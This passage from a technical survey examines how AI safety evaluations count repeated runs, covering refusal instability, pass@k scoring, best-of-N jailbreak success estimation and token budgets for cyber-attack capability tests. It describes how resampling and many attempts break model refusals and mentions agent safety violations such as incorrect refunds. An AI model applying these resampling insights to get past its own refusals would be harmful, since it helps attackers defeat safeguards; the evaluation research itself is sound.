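| Bhardwaj (Wald's test) | Limits on both errors at two chosen success rates | 78% fewer trials |
| Arviv and colleagues (group-sequential) | A limit on false alarms over a planned number of looks, if averages are roughly normal | 80% fewer examples for a margin of ±2.5 points |
| Zhou and colleagues (e-processes) | A limit on false verdicts whenever testing stops, with a pass that applies only to the auditor used | A known weakness proved in 15–25 trials |
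| *CELEUS* (confidence sequence) | An interval that stays valid whenever testing stops | 54–62% fewer graded items |
| Hsu and Shekhar (confidence sequence) | An interval that stays valid whenever testing stops, even with bad predictions | No single figure; random choice sometimes did better |
| Pilditch (Bayesian precision) | A narrow interval, with no limit on error rates | 57–97% fewer trials |

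The percentage savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers compared them with different baselines and aimed for different levels of precision. Most of the savings come from accuracy tests, where an estimate within 2 or 3 points is useful. Ruling out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent trials with no harmful results under any method, if those results are the only evidence.

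Stronger guarantees also require more trials for the same precision. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares an interval for one overall average with a design that keeps a separate valid interval for every subgroup and combines them. With J equally important and equally variable subgroups, the combined interval for the average is at least √J times as wide for the same number of trials. For a test covering 16 policy areas, this means an interval at least four times as wide, or at least 16 times as many trials for the same width. Testers who only need a verdict on the overall harm rate can avoid this by drawing cases from all the areas in the proportions they care about and analysing them together, but they can't then make an equally reliable claim about each area.

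## Experiments that repeat the same safety test

The number of times a test should run each prompt depends on how often the model's answer to it changes. Several experiments have measured how often answers change by running the same prompts repeatedly, usually between three and 100 times.

### Refusals over 20 runs

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, tested four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting values for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku in most of the analysis, graded the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than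 one label.

A single run matches the majority label 92.5% of the time, but this figure comes only from Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader. The majority label is the most common of the three labels over all 20 runs of a prompt. Agreement rises to 95.1% with three runs, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. The single-run agreement rate is by definition the average share of a prompt's runs that have its most common label. Larsen reports that share for every model with Claude as the grader, and it ranges from 93.8% for the two Qwen models to 96.5% for Gemma.

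These figures pool four temperatures, whereas most tests use one. Results for Llama 3.1 8B at each temperature show that instability grows as the temperature rises:

| Temperature | Prompts with more than one label in five runs (Claude grading) | One run matches the majority of five (Llama 70B grading) | Three runs match the majority of five (Llama 70B grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
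| 0.3 | 12.7% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The agreement rates are somewhat too high because each run is compared with a majority it helped decide. If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied otherwise, a single run would match the majority of five runs 69% of the time if it was one of the five, but 50% of the time if all five were new runs.

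Part of the instability comes from the grading. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature zero, and Claude still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. How partial help is classified matters more. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. The instability is also concentrated in one topic. For 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The overall rates are therefore a poor measure of how consistently these models refuse the most dangerous requests.

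Many changes on individual prompts cancel out, so the total score varies much less than the individual results do. If a single run differs from the majority on 7.5% of 876 prompts, the overall refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found similar cancellation with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Over four to eight repeats per model, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the total. The paper's main safety measure still moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

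Shifts of that size can reorder models with similar scores. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a 200-prompt test with greedy decoding ranked the same four model checkpoints differently in two runs. In one run, the checkpoints gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers. The researchers graded the saved answers from the other run five times each, and the grader gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them. Regrading saved answers does not measure how much the answers change between runs.

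### How a majority verdict hides rare harm

In one of Larsen's examples, a model received 20 requests for the same copyrighted passage. It refused ten times, gave partial help seven times and complied three times. Refusal was the most common label, but the model complied 15% of the time.

Suppose a test counts a prompt as harmful only if the model complies in most runs. If the model has a 15% chance of complying on each run, the test counts the prompt as harmful 15% of the time with one run, 6% with three, 3% with five and almost never with 20. More repeats make the verdict more stable, but only because the test labels the prompt "safe" more often. The average compliance rate across runs avoids this problem because its expected value is 15% for any number of runs.

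Three runs reproduce the most common label 95% of the time, but they miss compliance 61% of the time when its chance per run is 15%, and 97% of the time when its chance is 1%. Agreement with the majority is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing the number of repeats if the aim is to find rare harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that about three responses per prompt capture most of the observable vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). That can be true only of failures common enough to appear in the number of responses the study sampled.

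### Three runs against 100

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers stress components to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. A longer test then used 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

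With three runs, the four models had average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, but they looked very different after 100 runs:

| Result at temperature zero | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 3 runs per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Safety score implied by the labels, 100 runs per prompt | 0.876 | 0.924 |
| Harmful answers, 100 runs | 5.4% | 1.3% |
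| Harmful answers or no explicit refusal, 100 runs | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus incoherent answers, 100 runs | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Broadwater compares the safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 with the failure rates in the last row, and concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability. But the two measures are on different scales. The safety score gives half credit to an answer that does no direct harm but doesn't explicitly refuse, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Applying the safety score to the labels from the 100 runs gives Gemma 0.876, about 10 points lower than its score from three runs.

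The number of repeats can't explain the remaining gap. An average over three runs has the same expected value as an average over 100, so a shallow test is noisier but not biased towards safety. The shallow test had 270 runs, so the standard error of Gemma's score should be at most 1.7 points if the runs are independent. The gap is about six times that. A difference in grading, settings or prompts between the two phases seems a more likely explanation.

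The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful answers count, 11.4 times as often if missing refusals count too, and 2.5 times as often if incoherent answers are added. Someone choosing between these models would learn more from separate rates for each type of failure than from the combined rate.

Running each prompt more times did show which prompts fail intermittently. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of showing no failures in three runs, but only a 13% chance in 100. The share of prompts with no failures therefore fell for all four models. The extra runs help developers find and fix unstable refusals, even though the model is no less safe than it was after three runs.

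#### The April paper

Broadwater's second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), gives more detail about the shallow test. With three runs at temperature zero, 14.4% of responses failed on average, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures. Three models failed about 7% to 11% of the time and the fourth about 32%, so three runs were enough to reveal a substantial failure rate and one clear outlier. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs for most prompts.

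The April paper probably shares much of its data with the February paper. It is not an independent replication, and the two are best counted as one body of evidence. Both use the same four models and the same sampling schedule, and both report the same failure rates from a preliminary study of Gemma (5.5%, 6.8% and 7.6% at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0). The April paper states a different number of prompts, about 225, but it also describes taking five prompts per category, which would make 90 across the 18 categories listed in the February paper.

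The April and February papers also report different effects of temperature. The April paper reports that failures become more common as temperature rises. In the February paper's comparison on matched prompts, failure rates changed little for three models and fell for GPT-OSS-20B, from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8.

### Agents that repeat a task

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so a small difference early in a run can change the outcome. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero where they could, and left reasoning models at their default settings. They judged success using an answer key or the final state of a database, and used GPT-4o to grade breaches of safety rules.

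The preprint covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The published version has 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a benchmark run means one pass through a benchmark, five ordinary passes through both benchmarks by each of the 14 models account for only 140 of the over 500 runs. The rest presumably include the study's tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults.

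Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so the published version is the better source.

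The number of repeats also affects this score. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Two laboratories that use different numbers of repeats could therefore report different consistency scores for the same agent.

Most of this evidence concerns useful tasks, but it also matters for dangerous-capability tests. If an agent can complete a task but often fails, one failed run is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The study also found that recent models committed safety violations less often, and that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

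Two newer benchmarks repeat agent safety tests. *BARC-Bench* (2026) runs 110 tasks five times each and counts a task as safe only if all five attempts avoid a violation. GPT-6 Astra did best on this strict measure. An agent that behaves safely in 90% of attempts would pass only 59% of tasks if the attempts were independent. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) counts a test configuration as failed if any run ends in an unsafe action. Extra runs can only add failures under that rule, so the increase in failures it found for every model was inevitable. Its more useful finding is that many of the vulnerable configurations failed within the first few runs, while a smaller group took longer.

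### More repeats or more items

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues raised concerns about both prompts and repeats before these experiments, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (March 2025). They noted that common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use just 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also criticised testing one greedy response per prompt, since real chatbots usually sample their answers, and called for several responses under realistic settings. They acknowledged that small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and can be enough to show a large effect.

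Much of the later work also recommends repeating tests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a study by Fraser and colleagues, who found surprising variation in safety results after models received further training and concluded that multiple runs are necessary. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) recommends ten runs. It found that, for models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points.

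That comparison makes ten runs look more precise than they are, because the nine runs are a subset of the ten. With independent runs, this overlap alone would reduce a gap of 8.3 points to 0.9. By the same arithmetic, the ten-run score would be about 2.8 points from the long-run average, and the difference between two such scores would be about 4 points from its true value. Ten runs may be too few to detect the smallest differences the paper is meant to detect, about 5 points.

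Repeats also can't make a small set of prompts more representative, because they reduce only the variation between runs of the same item. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of repeats on a coding benchmark. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two versions of the prompt and a temperature of 0.3 for most models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score on similar problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most.

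Repeats could help more in refusal tests, but the gain still seems limited in Larsen's data. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of runs and matched its majority label for each prompt in 92.5%. Given these figures, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for its refusal rate on similar prompts by at most a third. Running about 2.2 times as many prompts once each would narrow it by at least as much.

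With a fixed number of runs, testing more prompts is also a safer way to find rare harm than repeating fewer prompts, provided the extra prompts come from the same population. Repeats of one prompt are related trials, like prompts from one template, so they can all miss a harm that only a few prompts trigger. The two designs do equally well if every prompt is equally likely to produce harm.

Repeating each item becomes more worthwhile when new items are expensive. If a new item costs c₁ and a run costs c₂, roughly √(W × c₁ / (B × c₂)) runs per item give the most precise estimate for a given budget, where W is the variance within items and B the variance between them. On the coding benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. An expert-written virology task could easily be that expensive relative to a run, but a refusal prompt from a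 public collection would not be.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per item, then spending the rest of the budget on new items unless the pilot shows that repeats would help. The pilot is necessary because a single run per item can't separate variance between items from variance between runs of the same item. The Princeton University researchers go further and want NIST to make multiple runs a basic requirement, because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake. The two positions are compatible because repeats suit claims about a fixed list of prompts or how consistently the model behaves, while claims about untested requests need new prompts.

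Neither choice removes grading error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences involving the grader accounted for 73% of the variance in ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Repeats can make grading errors worse if a request counts as a success after one successful attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ran 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each. A grader that looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, while manual inspection found at least one for about 42% of requests.

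### Unseen prompts and deployment

Broadwater multiplies Gemma's 19.5% failure rate by 100,000 queries to predict about 19,500 failures in deployment. That would be correct only if users sent the test's 90 prompts in equal proportions under the same conditions. Most users don't send harmful requests, and those who do can choose prompts that work better. Even if users sent similar prompts, the estimate would be uncertain because the 9,000 runs per model cover only 90 prompts. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the 95% interval for Gemma's rate would be about ±8 percentage points, the same as with one run per prompt.

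Repeating a prompt word for word also can't show what happens when someone phrases it differently. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning, and several models did markedly worse on GAIA as a result. A model could refuse one wording of a harmful request 100 times and comply with another.

The refusal experiments are further from deployment in other ways. Larsen sent direct requests, without a system prompt or jailbreak techniques, to models far smaller than today's leading ones, and cut off responses at 512 tokens (a few hundred words). Repeating that test more times could not have shown whether adding a system prompt would change the results. When Anthropic added one to Fable 5.1, the model's harmful responses dropped sharply.

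## Experiments that change how many attempts count as one

When a protocol allows 50 attempts per request, a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The resulting score measures something different from the share of individual attempts that succeed, but papers call both an attack success rate. Both can be calculated from the same runs.

### Three ways to score the same runs

The one-attempt rate is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, then

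pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ and pass^k = θᵏ.

In a red-team test, an attack succeeds when it produces the harmful outcome. The model behaves safely in all k attempts exactly when all k attacks fail, so pass^k for safe behaviour is 1 minus pass@k for the attack.

If a task has c successes in N runs, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(N, k),

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a. They give the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes.

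In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attacked two simulated company networks ten times each. It completed the attack on one, called The Last Ones, six times and the attack on the other, Cooling Tower, three times. The formulas turn those counts into very different scores:

| Simulated network | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
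|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 60% | 97% | 17% |
| Cooling Tower | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |

Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate on Cooling Tower is 7% to 65% for one attempt, which corresponds to 19% to 96% for at least one success in three attempts.

Substituting the observed success rate c/N for θ in the formulas for pass^k and pass@k gives biased estimates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 runs of each, describes both this shortcut and the unbiased method for pass^k. If an agent completes a task half the time, its true pass^5 is 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 4.8% on average with 20 runs. For pass@k, the shortcut's estimate is too low on average, so in a red-team test it makes the system look safer than it is.

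The unbiased formulas only work for k up to N. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that they also give zero for every k when no attempt has succeeded. Yet after ten failures on one task, the 95% upper limit on the one-attempt success rate is still 26%. At that rate, another ten attempts would have a 95% chance of including a success. In general, after N failures and no successes on a task, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in the next N attempts is 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% for the next k attempts takes about 58k failures with no successes.

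### Attackers, users and reliability

A persistent attacker needs only one success and can ignore the failures, so pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, fits that threat. For people who ask once, the right measure is the one-attempt rate, and multiplying it by the number of such requests gives the expected number of harmful answers. For a claim that an agent will work every time, the right measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

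*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a large gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, found such a gap for the model GLM-5.3-Flash. On one group of 48 tasks, the model solved 54% of them at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times.

Choosing the wrong rate can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. A dangerous-capability test that required three successes out of three would make Mythos Preview look almost incapable of attacking Cooling Tower, even though an attacker could try again after a failure. A company that advertised the 71% as reliability would overstate how reliable the model is.

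### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of single attempts. If every prompt has the same 2% chance, the share of prompts that fail at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the share stays at 2% however long the attacker continues. Many patterns between these extremes have the same average:

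| Prompts behind a 2% average | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail 2% of the time | 18% | 64% | practically 100% |
| Half fail 4% of the time, half never | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| A tenth fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The top and bottom rows show the limits of pass@k for a given average. It is highest when all prompts are equally risky and lowest when each prompt either always fails or never does. A test with one run per prompt can't distinguish these patterns, so it can't predict what happens under repeated attempts.

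A system that looks safer than another after one attempt per prompt can look less safe after 50. For example, a model with a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt looks safer after one attempt than a model that always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. After 50 independent attempts per prompt, the first model will have failed at least once on about 64% of prompts, while the second will still have failed on only 5%.

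The low figures in the bottom row apply only to someone who keeps sending the same prompt. In every row, a person who sends 50 prompts drawn at random has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attacker who can reword a request may do much better than the prompt-by-prompt rate implies, because a new wording can have a different chance of success.

### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues, who made the comparison, had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. For their own method, they sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they graded one response per request.

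A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. The difference in the number of attempts could therefore produce a large gap even if the methods were equally good. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using the candidate prompts it generates as it runs. They didn't run this comparison, so it remains unclear which method is stronger.

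One experiment tested whether the sampling settings matter. It used the same 100 requests, with 49 responses to each under each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model, and then added two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose much more steadily with temperature.

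Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on requests that had almost never succeeded. As a result, the average one-attempt success rate barely changed, but more requests could be broken with enough tries. Moving up the table of 2% averages has the same effect. The pattern is less clear for the smaller 7B model, because its one-attempt rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

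#### Resampling without an attack

Another part of the study used 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues. That comparison allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best attack method scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The main text reports the 83% result for the 7B model, but an appendix lists the 13B model for this set of requests.

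The experiment shows that an attack method should have to beat plain resampling with the same number of tries. It is weaker evidence about how unsafe the model is, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu's and had found that some of the 160 requests were harmless.

If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 39% of unbreakable requests after 50 attempts and for 98% after 392. A judge that is accurate enough for measuring a one-attempt rate can therefore be useless for pass@k. Testers can reduce these false successes by having people check the flagged responses, stopping at the first confirmed success for each request.

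#### Top and best

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers also use the term "top-1" for two different calculations. Suppose an attacker has three prompt templates and each works on a different third of the requests. The success rate is 100% if the attacker may try all three on every request, but 33% if the attacker must use the same one throughout. They call the first kind of measure "top" and the second "best".

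The best template's success rate also needs to be measured on new requests. If 50 templates each have a true success rate of 5% and each is tried on 100 requests, the highest score will typically be about 10%, by luck alone. On new requests, the same template would score about 5%.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running every request 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a method called SABER that predicts the result from 100 attempts per request. SABER assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It fits the curve to the number of successes on each request. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, the prediction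 for a larger number N is

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The parameter α describes how many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one attempt. With α = 0.37, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves 43% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. If 75% of requests have been broken after 100 attempts, SABER predicts 89% after 1,000. With α = 0.16, 69% of the unbroken requests would remain so after a tenfold increase, and the success rate would rise more slowly. The formula therefore implies that a small α means slow growth, although one passage in the paper associates it with fast growth.

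Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of those attempts for the prediction. SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treats any request that fails in all 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the 12 errors in the results average 1.66.

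The experiment also produced a real example of two attack methods switching rank as the number of attempts grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the first method succeeded in about 27% of single attempts and the second in about 15%, as estimated from the fitted curves. The second method had overtaken the first by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

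#### How far to trust the prediction

The average error makes SABER look somewhat more accurate than it is, because five of the 12 true rates were above 98%, which left little room for error. The largest error was 6 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. The errors also look larger when compared with the share of requests on which every attempt fails. In one case, SABER predicted that all 1,000 attempts would fail on 3.6% of requests, but they all failed on only 1.3%.

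SABER assumes that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. It also assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution across requests. Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests did not reject that distribution in nine of the 12 combinations, gave a marginal result in one and rejected it in two.

SABER always predicts that every request will eventually succeed, because its Beta curve doesn't allow for requests that never can. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), many requests failed all 100 attempts, so the paper had to add a separate group with a success rate of exactly zero. Even then the curve fitted poorly, because some requests succeeded almost every time and many others only rarely. 100 attempts also aren't enough to show whether the requests that always failed could ever succeed. A request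 with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The predictions also include the judge's mistakes, so they can accurately predict the judge's verdicts and still be a poor estimate of the harm. For one combination of attack and model, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts it will report a success for 63% of the requests that never produce a harmful response.

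Adding requests improves the prediction more than adding attempts per request. In a simulated example with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of α from about 1,000 requests with ten attempts each. Using fewer requests increased the error, from about 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.9 with 40.

### Token and time budgets in capability tests

In tests of what AI agents can do, the budget is usually a cap on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), time or money. An agent with a larger cap can explore more, notice its mistakes and start again, so one long run can contain many attempts.

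McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The average gain from raising the usual published budget varied greatly:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget (upper end) | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
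|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models levelled off within it. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

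#### Attempts inside a run

In this study, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Compared with scoring only the first answer, this raised scores by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it was not. A report that said only "one run per task" would leave out how many answers each run allowed.

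Whether this is realistic depends on the task. An agent breaking into a computer can often see whether it has succeeded, so repeated tries with feedback are a fair model of a real attack. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell which of several answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

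They also held total tokens fixed and compared one long run with ten shorter ones, which counted as a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. More attempts can therefore make a model look less capable if each attempt is too short to finish the task.

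#### Dangerous cyber tasks

Cyber tests show the largest effects on a dangerous capability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing firm Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap per run rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Each further gain therefore costs more, but the average run with a 50-million-token cap cost only about $10.

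AISI also estimates 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also makes the trend among recent models about 60% steeper, so the horizon doubles in about five eighths of the time.

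The longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours when it published its earlier trend, so the 14-hour estimate goes beyond the tasks it tested unless it has since added longer ones. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap for that trend because models succeeded too often without the cap for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low cap makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. A regulator could reasonably use the capped results to track progress but reject them as evidence that a model is safe.

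Low token limits cause failures on the hardest tasks first. AISI combined 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, and found that the number of tokens needed to complete a task rises almost in proportion to the time a human would take. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

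#### Scores that never level off

A common solution is to raise the budget until the score stops improving. In a July note, METR (2026) observes that this gives no well-defined result if the score never levels off. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. METR describes the alternative of fixing a target score and reporting the spending needed to reach it, but a model that can't reach the target then has no finite result.

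METR also funded and helped develop MirrorCode, a benchmark with very large budgets (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). It asks agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark with METR, runs each task three times and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) contrasts this with the $1 to $10 per task that many software benchmarks allow, and describes one MirrorCode run, evidently under a looser time limit, that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%.

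Testers can estimate success rates at several budgets from one set of completed runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this by checking whether each run had succeeded before it reached a lower cap. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget. On a defensive task, investigating security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be false if the agent is told its limit and can adjust to it.

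### How large the budget should be

The case for large budgets is that attackers can afford them. At about $10 a run, ten attempts at one of AISI's cyber tasks cost about $100, and failed attempts have few other consequences for the attacker if nobody is watching. A model can then pass a safety test that uses a single short run, even though it would succeed for almost anyone who persisted. Budgets that a laboratory can easily afford today may be affordable for everyone in a year or two, as prices fall.

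The main objection to counting many attempts as one is that almost any system fails if attacked enough times. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking a system, 30,000 independent attempts will break it 95% of the time. A system with a one-in-100 chance per attempt would almost certainly break too, so both would probably fail the same test, even though the first takes 100 times as many attempts to break on average. Real attackers may also have to get past account bans and monitoring, which most tests leave out.

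This objection is a good reason to reject a pass-or-fail rule with unlimited attempts, but it doesn't justify reporting only one attempt. Testers can report how many attempts a success takes. Feng and colleagues calculated how many attempts per request it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. In three combinations, the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, and SABER's predictions from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197. The average number of attempts is less useful, because a few very resistant requests can greatly increase it. Under the Beta model, the average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, which was the case in ten of the 12 combinations.

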